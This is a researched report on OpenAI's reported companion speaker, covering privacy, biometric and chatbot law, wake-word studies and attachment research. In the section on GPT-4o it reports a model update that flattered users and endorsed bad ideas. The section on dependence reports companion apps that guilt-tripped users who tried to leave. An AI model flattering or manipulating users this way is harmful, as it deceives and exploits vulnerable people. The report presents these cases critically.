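But many people use chatbots for things that work badly on a speaker. Gottfried and colleagues report that about four in ten American adults use them to search for information, which a speaker could do. The next most common use is work, at 38 percent of employed adults, and work tasks such as reading a spreadsheet are hard to do by voice. Only one in ten use chatbots for emotional support, and fewer for companionship, where a voice with a personality might appeal most.

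Age is another complication, because the people most likely to use ChatGPT may not be the ones who would benefit most from a speaker. Among adults under 50, 57 percent use ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults. But eMarketer sees people over 65 as the bigger opportunity for health uses on speakers, because relatively few of them have started using speakers that way.

ChatGPT users may not be very loyal, either. Horne's July report on the device, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (2026), ran with a poll asking readers whether they had left ChatGPT. Of 531 votes, 59 percent said they had moved to another assistant and 26 percent said they were staying. The Pew survey, which is far better evidence, found that use was growing. Still, switching chatbots takes a minute on a phone, and someone who prefers Gemini or Claude next year may regret buying a speaker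 that runs only ChatGPT.

Better conversation might keep people using the speaker. GPT-Live handles interruptions much better than OpenAI's earlier voice modes, which should make long exchanges more pleasant. Michael Shappe, an Android Authority reader whom Walker quotes, doubts that people need this: "Nobody really needs an LLM for their daily personal assistant." He wants a reliable version of the old Google Assistant. Amazon says people now ask Alexa for more complex things, which partly answers his objection, but it hasn't said how many people do so or how often.

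### Is a camera useful without a screen?

Amazon reached the market first with this combination. On October 28, 2026, it began selling the Echo Studio with Home Camera, a large speaker with a camera and no screen, for $249.99. Amazon suggests holding up a board game so Alexa can explain the rules, or a box of cereal to reorder it. Owners can also check on the room from their phones.

In *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*, Kerns (2026) called these uses contrived and noted that the best place for sound may have a poor view of the room. According to Hüber's German review, *Echo Studio mit Home-Kamera und Echo Dot im Test*, an optional stand lets owners tilt the speaker but not turn it.

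A small portable speaker would largely avoid the placement problem, since its owner could pick it up and point it at the boiler. But people already do that with a phone, which has a screen to show what is in the picture. The camera would be most useful when someone can't easily hold a phone, such as while kneading dough, or when the speaker detects something without being asked. The February report described the second use, but no speaker on sale has yet shown that people want it.

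Amazon charges $30 more for the Echo Studio with a camera than for the otherwise identical one without, which gives a rough idea of what it thinks the camera is worth. It still sells the plain version "for those who prefer no camera," according to *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see* (Popa, 2026). OpenAI hasn't said whether it will offer that choice.

### Music, lights and answers that need a picture

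OpenAI would also start with fewer connections to other devices in the home. Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan in the past year, according to Maruyama. Amazon's new $99.99 Echo Dot has a built-in hub that can connect directly to lights, locks and thermostats. Someone with 20 devices set up in Google Home would have to connect them again to OpenAI's speaker, and would notice immediately if one stopped working.

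OpenAI has ways to narrow this gap. Many newer appliances support Matter, a shared standard that lets products from different companies work together, and ChatGPT has been able to connect to Spotify since October 2025. Shopping may be harder. Amazon has blocked Meta's AI shopping agent, Muse, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called outside agents "still not great, nor more convenient," as Constantin reported. If Amazon blocks OpenAI too, the speaker won't be able to order from the store where many Americans buy their household goods.

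Leaving out a screen gives the owner nothing to scroll through, which fits Altman's promise of calm, but it makes some answers much worse. A person can compare six flights on a screen in a few seconds, while a voice has to read them out one by one. Google's smart displays are also getting a button that lists the websites behind an answer, according to Keverenge, and a speaker without a screen can't show such a list. OpenAI could send the list to the owner's phone, which would work well enough, but the speaker was supposed to make the phone less necessary.

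## What would it record at home, and which laws would apply?

To do what the reports describe, OpenAI's speaker would need at least five kinds of data: speech, images, face templates, habits and purchases. OpenAI hasn't explained how it would handle any of them. Some of the data would come from people who don't own the speaker.

| Data | Reported feature that needs it | Whose data, apart from the owner's |
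|---|---|---|
| Speech | Talking with ChatGPT; using nearby conversations for context | Children, guests, callers on speakerphone, and neighbors through an open window |
| Images | Questions about objects; sensing the surroundings | Children and guests in view; neighbors and passersby if the camera faces a window |
| Face templates | Purchases approved by face | Enrolled family members, and possibly anyone whose face the speaker checks and rejects |
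| Habits | Suggestions without being asked | Family members with the same routine, and people who email the owner |
| Purchases | Shopping by voice | Children who ask for things, and guests or neighbors for whom the owner buys something |

Habits are the least obvious item because software would infer them from weeks of sound, pictures and messages, without anyone typing them in. *FeatureSense* (2025), a paper on always-on microphones, lists what household sound alone could reveal, including whether a child is home alone and whether the house is empty. A camera would make both easier to detect.

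Observing the household seems to have been part of the plan since at least the summer of 2025, when, according to heise, the internal presentation about a speaker that watches its users took place.

### Guests haven't agreed to anything

The owner of a speaker can agree to its terms in an app, but that agreement doesn't cover a friend who comes to dinner. Researchers call the friend a bystander, someone whose data a device collects but who neither owns nor meaningfully controls it. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) describes three groups of bystanders: visitors, people who live in the home, and uninvolved people such as neighbors. It reports that people who don't know the owner well often feel uneasy about monitoring, while family and close friends tend to worry less.

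Some bystanders also can't easily object. A friend can ask the host to unplug the speaker, but a cleaner or nanny who asks may be risking a job. According to *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), domestic workers often face surveillance in the homes where they work and have no say in it, and bystanders in general often don't know a device is there or what it does. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) found that companies' privacy policies rarely explain what happens to the data of people who aren't users.

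Even a guest who knows about the speaker may not expect what it does later. A friend who tells the owner about a job interview over coffee hasn't chosen to have the speaker wish her luck in front of a colleague the following week. Privacy researchers use the term contextual integrity for the idea that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which someone disclosed it. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that helps people remember things, cites tests in which language models reasoned poorly about such norms even when they could recite privacy policies. Privacy was also the first limitation that participants in the REMORA study raised.

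People who worry about a smart speaker mostly respond in simple ways, such as muting it or moving it to another room. *REMORA* notes that their worries often don't match what the device does, and *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) reports that users are generally confused about when speakers record and what they capture. Many people buy the device despite their concerns because they value the convenience more.

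Proactive assistance also raises newer worries. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of speaker owners in Saudi Arabia, asked participants what they would do if their speaker overheard plans for a family gathering and ordered food without being told to.

A portable speaker would be easy to put in a drawer when guests arrive, but its owner could also carry it into a bedroom, where many people would never install a fixed camera. Asking every visitor for permission would be awkward, and few hosts would keep doing it. It would be more realistic for the speaker to collect so little about guests that there is little to ask permission for, for example by taking a picture only on request and deleting it after it answers.

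### How often do speakers record by mistake?

A speaker sometimes mistakes another sound for its wake word and starts sending audio to its maker. Two research groups measured how often this happened in 2020.

For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven speakers and repeated most of the tests 12 times. They filmed the speakers' lights and recorded network traffic to detect activations, and discarded cases where a character said the wake word. The worst devices activated by mistake 0.40 times an hour on average. At that rate, four hours of television a day would cause about 580 false activations a year. Most false activations in the tests were short, but one in ten on Apple's HomePod lasted at least 10 seconds, which is long enough to record something private.

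The researchers found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly. The often-repeated figure of up to 19 accidental recordings a day comes from coverage of their preliminary results, which they later replaced.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, put 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber, one meter from a loudspeaker, and attached a light sensor to each. Over 13 days' worth of English-language television, news and recorded speech, they confirmed the following numbers of false triggers:

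| Wake word | False triggers in 13 days of audio | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" (Microsoft) | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| "Alexa" (Amazon) | 100 | 3 hours |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 14 hours |
| "Hey Siri" (Apple) | 9 | 35 hours |

The phrases that triggered speakers by mistake often sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri." The big makers also ran a second check on their servers and stopped the speaker if that check didn't detect the wake word. For some wake words, though, the second check missed about half of the false triggers. It also needed audio, so the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined uploaded at least one or two seconds of speech even when the check caught a false trigger.

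These results are dated because makers have since updated or discontinued the speakers, none of which ran a large language model at the time. More recent evidence comes mostly from lawsuits. Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that Siri recorded private conversations, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in autumn 2025. Owners could claim up to $20 per device, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant, subject to a judge's approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing. The settlements don't show how often accidental recordings happen today.

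If OpenAI's speaker listens continuously, as the February report suggested, it would send OpenAI everything it hears by design, even when it doesn't answer, so no recording would be accidental. In Agora's phone test, GPT-Live answered background voices about 48 times an hour, 120 times as often as the worst speakers in the Dubois study activated by mistake. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, since Agora had opened voice mode deliberately and played voices nonstop.

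### What Amazon kept, and what Ring's staff watched

In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced two cases against Amazon businesses. Both were settled without a trial, so the accusations below come from the government's complaints.

Amazon had assured Alexa customers that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, but according to the complaint in the Alexa case, it kept some of that data for years and used it to improve Alexa. It also kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their removal, and even then it failed to delete the transcripts from all of its databases. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

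Amazon paid a $25 million penalty, or about $31 for each of those children. The court order requires it to delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The order also bars Amazon from using recordings to create or improve its products if customers have asked it to delete them.

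Makers of voice models might want to keep recordings of children because children speak differently from adults. In the Amazon case, the FTC noted that these recordings gave the company a valuable database for training Alexa to understand children. OpenAI could benefit from the same kind of data.

The case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, is more relevant to OpenAI's planned indoor camera. According to the FTC, Ring let any employee or contractor see customers' private videos. Over several months, one employee watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. Ring also used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent.

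Ring's weak security also let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some of the hackers used the cameras' speakers to threaten families and shout racist insults at children. Ring paid $5.8 million and had to delete videos and face data it had obtained before 2018, along with anything it had built from them. The FTC later sent 117,044 refunds averaging about $48.

### When Amazon stopped letting people keep recordings at home

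For a few years, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings," which made the speaker turn speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. Amazon ended this option on March 28, 2025, because its new AI features depended on processing in the cloud, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

Amazon said that less than 0.03 percent of customers used the setting. That figure is weak evidence that few customers cared, because most of them couldn't have turned it on. The setting worked on only three models, in English, in the United States.

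Amazon moved the people who had used it to a setting under which it processes recordings but doesn't save them. That setting turns off personalization, according to The Conversation (2025). *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that it affects Alexa's voice ID, which tells members of a household apart. OpenAI would face the same trade-off, since a speaker that stores nothing can't suggest an early night before a morning meeting.

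### What the law requires before a company scans a face

The strictest laws usually apply to face templates but not to ordinary photographs. Some also cover voiceprints, the equivalent for voices.

| Law | What a company needs first | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Written notice and a signed release | Anyone whose data the company took | $1,000 for negligence; $5,000 for an intentional or reckless violation (or actual damages, if higher) |
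| Texas biometric law (2009) | Notice and consent, not necessarily in writing | The state attorney general | $25,000 per violation |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (2018) | Usually explicit consent | National regulators; individuals can also seek compensation | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| US children's privacy rule (revised 2025) | Consent from a parent of a child under 13 | The FTC and state attorneys general | More than $50,000 per violation |

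Illinois's law matters most in practice because individuals can sue under it. In 2019, the state's supreme court ruled that they don't have to show actual harm. In 2023, it ruled that a company could commit a new violation with every scan. White Castle, the restaurant chain being sued in that case, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its workers' fingerprints. The state changed the law in August 2024, so a person can now recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. The amendment also made clear that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

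Individuals can't sue under Texas's biometric privacy law, but the state's attorney general can. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over face recognition on Facebook, and Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2025 over several privacy claims. Since January 2026, the law has exempted some uses of biometric data in developing AI, but not systems that identify particular people, such as a face check for purchases.

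The EU's rules prohibit processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, and explicit consent is the most likely one here. People who use data for purely household purposes are exempt, which would help the speaker's owner but not OpenAI. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be $800 million based on OpenAI's $20 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the EU's data protection board recommended identifying a voice only when the user starts the process, rather than constantly analyzing every voice in the room. The same approach would make sense for faces.

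Eavesdropping laws could also apply to conversations. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, while California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. If the host leaves the room and two guests keep talking next to the speaker, perhaps neither has consented.

### A dinner guest in Chicago

Suppose a guest spends four hours at a friend's home in Chicago. The friend set up the speaker and signed OpenAI's release in the app. Once a minute, the speaker measures the guest's face to check whether it is the owner's, finds no match and discards the measurements.

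The guest hasn't signed anything, and the host can't sign for another adult. Illinois law covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" and has no exception for scans that fail to find a match. The guest therefore has a plausible claim, but OpenAI would have at least two defenses.

If the speaker did all its matching locally, OpenAI could argue that it never collected the guest's face data. It could cite a 2022 decision in which an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim against Apple over Face ID because the data stayed on customers' own phones, under their control. But Apple's customers had chosen to enroll their faces, and the guest hadn't. The defense would be much weaker if the face measurements went to OpenAI's servers.

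The other argument is that measurements of a stranger's face don't identify anyone. In 2024, a federal appeals court in San Francisco accepted a version of this argument when it found that Facebook's face measurements of people without accounts, taken from photos their friends had uploaded, couldn't identify anyone. The court also said that the Illinois law protects people who don't use a company's product, even when it is hard to ask for their consent. Illinois courts don't have to follow either conclusion.

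If the guest won, the 2024 amendment would limit damages to $1,000 for negligence, or $5,000 if OpenAI had been reckless. Under the 2023 ruling, the speaker's 240 scans could have meant $240,000 in damages.

A class action could still be expensive. If OpenAI sold a million speakers in the United States, about 37,000 would probably be in Illinois, based on its share of the population. If each of those speakers' owners had five different guests, damages of $1,000 per guest would total $185 million for 185,000 people. OpenAI would take in $350 million from selling all million speakers at $350. Judges can award less.

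The easiest solution is to leave out facial recognition in some states. Google doesn't offer familiar face detection on its Nest cameras in Illinois, and Ring excluded Illinois and Texas when it introduced a similar feature in December 2025. OpenAI could do the same, or make the speaker check a face only after someone starts a purchase and asks it to look.

### Children at home, and other people's children

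The federal rule on children's privacy covers services aimed at children under 13 and general services whose operators know that a particular user is under 13. Photographs, video and recordings of a child's voice have counted as personal information since 2013. The 2025 revision, which companies had to follow by April 2026, added face templates and voiceprints. It also requires companies to have a written policy on how long they keep children's data and forbids them from keeping it indefinitely.

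OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, and it could describe the speaker as a product for adults, but that would be unconvincing for a device in a family kitchen. If a parent set up a profile for a seven-year-old, OpenAI would know the child's age and need the parent's consent. It would be harder to decide whether OpenAI "knows" the age of a child who just starts talking to the speaker.

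Consent is even harder to get for visiting children, because the parents who own the speaker can't give it for a classmate who comes over to play. The rule does allow a company to collect a child's spoken request without parental consent if it uses the recording only to respond and deletes it immediately. A question about dinosaurs would qualify, but not if OpenAI kept the recording in the owner's chat history.

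### What OpenAI does with ChatGPT recordings now

OpenAI hasn't published a privacy policy for the speaker, as far as anyone has reported by early December 2026. ChatGPT's privacy rules are the best available guide, although OpenAI might write different ones for a device.

When someone dictates a message to ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps the audio for as long as the chat stays in their history. If they delete the chat, OpenAI deletes the audio within 30 days, with some exceptions for reasons such as security, according to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*. In 2025, OpenAI's help pages described much the same rule for audio and video from live voice conversations.

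OpenAI may also use what people type, upload or record to train its models unless they opt out. ConductAtlas, a site that publishes automated summaries of companies' policies, reports that the US policy effective September 10, 2026 covers images, audio and video. Recordings have had a separate setting. Guideflow's *How to stop ChatGPT from using your audio recordings for model training* shows a switch labeled "Include your audio recordings." In 2025, OpenAI said that it trained on audio and video from voice chats only if the user chose to share them, but it could still train on the transcripts if the general training setting was on.

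OpenAI says users can start a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in their history, creates no memories and isn't used for training. A guest mode on the speaker could work the same way, but the owner would have to remember to turn it on.

These rules don't fit a shared speaker very well. People can delete individual chats they had on a phone, but a speaker that listens all afternoon may produce one long recording of several people that only the account holder could delete. Under EU law, a guest could ask OpenAI to erase their voice, but OpenAI might first have to identify the guest's voice to find the right recordings.

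Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months. It covered chats from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A future order could cover recordings the speaker makes in people's homes.

### Which protections would help?

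No report describes a shutter or a mute button on OpenAI's speaker, though Bloomberg's August report mentions lights that show when the device is listening. Common protections such as these guard against different risks.

| Protection | What it does well | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Keeps raw sound and pictures away from the maker's staff and servers | The speaker still observes guests, and requests that need a large model still go to the cloud |
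| Camera shutter | Physically blocks the picture, even if someone hacks the software | Speech, and everything the camera saw before someone closed it |
| Indicator light | Warns people that the speaker is recording | It stops nothing, and guests may not see it or know what it means |
| Deletion | Limits what a later hacker, employee or court can obtain | Anything that someone has already viewed or used for training |

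Processing data on the device would probably help most, because OpenAI would have less data to protect or delete. It suits the face check especially well, since phones already check faces this way. But the speaker can't process conversations on its own as long as GPT-Live runs in a data center, so owners would still have to trust OpenAI with whatever they say to it.

Indicator lights on smart speakers have been fairly reliable. Schönherr and colleagues found that the speakers sent audio only while their lights were on, except for a Xiaomi model that seemed to upload some speech with its light off. A speaker with a camera would need a separate light for the camera, preferably wired to the camera's power supply so that software couldn't switch off the light while the camera was on.

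A shutter is the simplest protection for a guest to understand, because anyone can see whether it is closed. But closing it would disable the face check and any suggestions based on what the camera sees, so an owner who paid over $300 for those features would have a good reason to leave it open.

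## What could a humanlike companion do to its users?

OpenAI reportedly wants people to use its speaker for companionship as well as practical tasks. According to Constantin's summary, Bloomberg's sources said in July 2026 that it would "behave like a humanlike companion." It would have a personality and get to know its owner over time. Horne, summarizing the same report, calls it an AI companion, meaning an AI product designed for a continuing personal relationship with its user.

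Built In lists the device's personality among the problems that OpenAI and Ive have reportedly struggled to solve. One person told the Financial Times in October 2025 that the idea was "a friend who's a computer who isn't your weird AI girlfriend." That is a sensible goal, but OpenAI can't fully control whether a lonely owner ends up with a friend or a girlfriend.

### Voice, movement and speaking first

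People readily see minds in things that move or speak aloud, and a typed chatbot does neither. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as living things. In 2016, Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley found that people were more likely to think a human had written a text if they heard a person read it aloud.

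A speaker that talks first could also strengthen attachment. A person has to open a chatbot, but a speaker can start the conversation by asking how a job interview went, which also shows that it has kept track of the interview. This effect is plausible, but there is much less experimental evidence for it.

Attachment also differs from first impressions. In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring it in randomized trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached to them. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so toning down the speaker's personality a little might not make owners less attached.

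### Does a voice make people more dependent than text does?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the effects of chatbot use in a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations on any topic they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

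Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An early version of the paper reported some benefits from voice at moderate use, but the later abstract reports no significant effects.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but let each person decide how much to use it. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonelier people may talk to a chatbot more. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that could increase both loneliness and use.

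People confided more when typing than when speaking, perhaps because others can't overhear typing. By that logic, they might tell a speaker in a shared kitchen even less. Software that classified the chatbot's messages judged that about 14 percent of those in the engaging voice ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 3 percent of those in text. Fang and colleagues suggest the voice mode may have cut people off before they finished a thought. GPT-Live handles pauses better, so this problem may have shrunk.

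### What happened when people gave up AI

Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it couldn't show how they would have fared without one. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI services.

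The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. They also saw more people in person. Their working hours and emotional state didn't change significantly.

About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. At home, an owner could easily ask the speaker about baking time instead of asking somebody in the next room. The speaker could therefore leave some owners slightly lonelier even if OpenAI removed its personality entirely.

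The effect is small, though, and the study has weaknesses. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Participants knew which group they were in, and all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more, but heavier daily users didn't, which is odd if time spent with AI causes the loneliness.

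*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being.

### Who might be better off with it?

Other experiments support the case for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes tests in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-focused assistant. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and the relief came from "feeling heard." In a six-week study, college students who used a companion designed for wellness improved in emotional and general well-being relative to students who didn't get the app.

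Still, in a direct comparison that the review cites, people who texted a randomly assigned peer every day became less lonely than people who texted an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. But a housebound person may have no peer to text, and without the speaker may have no conversation at all that day.

Quiroz-Gutierrez compares the planned speaker to ElliQ, a device with moving parts that looks like a desk lamp and prompts its owner with jokes or questions several times a day. New York State's Office for the Aging gave ElliQ to hundreds of older residents and in 2023 reported a 95 percent reduction in loneliness. The program had no comparison group, so that figure deserves little weight.

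Trials of Paro, a furry robot seal, are more informative. In a 2013 trial with 40 residents of a New Zealand care home, people who spent time with Paro became less lonely than those who did other activities. In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial with 415 Australian care-home residents with dementia. Some got Paro, some got the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and others got their usual care. The working robot held people's attention better than the switched-off one, but it was no better for their mood or agitation. People with dementia may respond differently from OpenAI's typical customer, but the speaker's moving parts could likewise make it more engaging without making it more helpful.

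### What GPT-4o taught OpenAI

OpenAI has already had trouble with a personality that people liked too much. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had noticed the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measurements and trials with users looked good.

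An owner's approval of a smart speaker is a poor measure of whether the device is good for them. A companion that learns over several years what pleases one person could start to flatter them.

OpenAI also had trouble retiring GPT-4o. When it replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users mourned GPT-4o as a friend, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, though that was hundreds of thousands of people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a paper on what happens when companies change or withdraw AI companions, predicts that the harm will vary with the relationship and with how the company handles the change. OpenAI releases new models every few months, so the speaker's personality could change overnight even though the device looked the same.

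The most serious accusations concern self-harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations about suicide with ChatGPT, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

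OpenAI has since added parental controls, reminders to take breaks and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. It also began testing new models for emotional reliance. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Each figure represented about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. At those rates, a million speakers with one user each would have about 1,500 people in each group, and a device sold as a companion would probably attract more of them.

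### Is the speaker a "companion chatbot"?

California regulates these products under *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

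The law excludes some smart speakers, but the exclusion has conditions.

| Part of the 2025 definition | Does the reported speaker fit? |
|---|---|
| Gives adaptive, humanlike replies in ordinary language | Yes, if it runs GPT-Live |
| Can meet a user's social needs, for example through humanlike features | Probably, given the personality Bloomberg describes |
| Can sustain a relationship across several conversations | Probably, because it would learn about its owner over time |
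| Isn't a stand-alone speaker that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to elicit emotional responses | Probably, because the reported design aims to do both |

OpenAI's speaker probably wouldn't be exempt if it works as described, though an Echo that only sets timers most likely would be. The law firm ZwillGen reads the exclusions to mean that the duties apply once a system can serve someone's social or emotional needs. The Future of Privacy Forum is less certain in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because companies could disagree about when repeated conversations become a "sustained" relationship.

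Sharing the speaker complicates this further, because it might remember one parent's worries for months and only play music for everyone else. The law's definition depends on what the system can do, so one such relationship would probably be enough to meet it. CalMatters (2025) names ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the law covers, so OpenAI should already have most of the required procedures.

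Those procedures may work badly out loud. On a phone, a crisis number appears privately on the screen. If a smart speaker reads it out in the kitchen, the rest of the family may overhear and realize that someone is in crisis. OpenAI could send the number to the person's phone, but only if the speaker can identify who is talking.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, has a narrower definition. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It might cover a speaker that asks why its owner seems sad, but not one that suggests an early night. The law also exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, so whether it covers OpenAI's speaker could depend partly on whether the company advertises it as a companion or as a computer for busy people.

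### Children without an account

A seven-year-old who can't open a ChatGPT account could still talk to a speaker in her kitchen. ChatGPT's parental controls work by linking a teenager's account to a parent's, so they wouldn't protect her. Software that estimates age from how an account is used would be working from the whole family's activity mixed together.

California's protections for children have the same gap, because they apply only to a user the company "knows is a minor." For those users, the company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and take steps against sexual content. It must also, by default, suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, so a child who chats for ten minutes at a time would probably never hear that reminder.

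Children may also trust the speaker more readily. In a small 2017 study by Stefania Druga and colleagues, children aged 3 to 10 who played with talking devices mostly found them friendly and trustworthy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teens in which 12 percent had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter 2025 bill that would have restricted children's access to systems that retain personal information and ask unprompted emotional questions. The speaker Bloomberg describes is close to such a system. Penalties would have reached $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday. Technology companies argued that the bill was so broad it would take away useful tools such as AI tutors.

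In September 2026, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026), on toys with companion chatbots. The office of Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, described it as a four-year moratorium on making and selling such toys for children under 16. A speaker sold to adults is probably not a toy, but the act also amended the section that contains the 2025 definitions, so OpenAI would have to check the speaker exclusion again. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed limits on chatbot sessions the same day.

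### Would OpenAI profit from dependence?

With a flat subscription, OpenAI wants owners to keep paying, and someone who would miss the speaker is less likely to cancel. It has no reason to want them to talk all day, since every minute costs it money, but advertising would make long conversations more profitable.

Some companion apps already exploit their users' attachment. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In their experiments, these messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. OpenAI has strong reasons to avoid this, including the lawsuits, but a speaker that can start conversations would have more opportunities to manipulate users.

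*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that AI companions can be very useful to isolated people, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people who already lack support. A widower who talks to the speaker every morning might feel better all day, or he might stop going to the café where he used to talk to people. Asking him whether he likes the speaker wouldn't show which had happened.

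### What a trial of the speaker would have to measure

A good trial would randomly assign whole households, because everyone at home could use the speaker. Some would get the companion version, some would get the same device with a plain assistant that never speaks first, and some would get no speaker until the trial ended. Comparing the two versions would isolate the effect of the personality and unprompted speech, much as comparing Paro with a switched-off seal isolated the effect of its movement.

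Researchers would need to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and sleep for everyone in the household, not just the buyer. They should plan separate analyses for people who live alone and for children, and get parents' consent to study the children. They should also record what happens when users go without the speaker for a week, since distress at losing it could reveal a dependence that daily satisfaction scores would miss.

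The trial would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the loneliness effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. It would need more because members of the same household tend to resemble each other, though measuring people before and after would reduce the number. It should also last at least six months, because results after one month may mostly reflect the novelty of a new device.

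## When could it go on sale, and what could delay it?

OpenAI's speaker is unlikely to reach customers before March 2027. Welinder told a court in February 2026 that it wouldn't ship before the end of February 2027, and Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI planned to unveil it in 2026 and start selling it in 2027. OpenAI had not unveiled it by early December. *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*, a Free Press Journal article about the claims OpenAI filed on November 27, still describes the company as preparing to enter the hardware market.

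OpenAI could miss its target of showing the speaker by December 31 without delaying the sale. Companies often unveil a device only weeks before it goes on sale, so OpenAI could show the speaker in February and still ship it in March.

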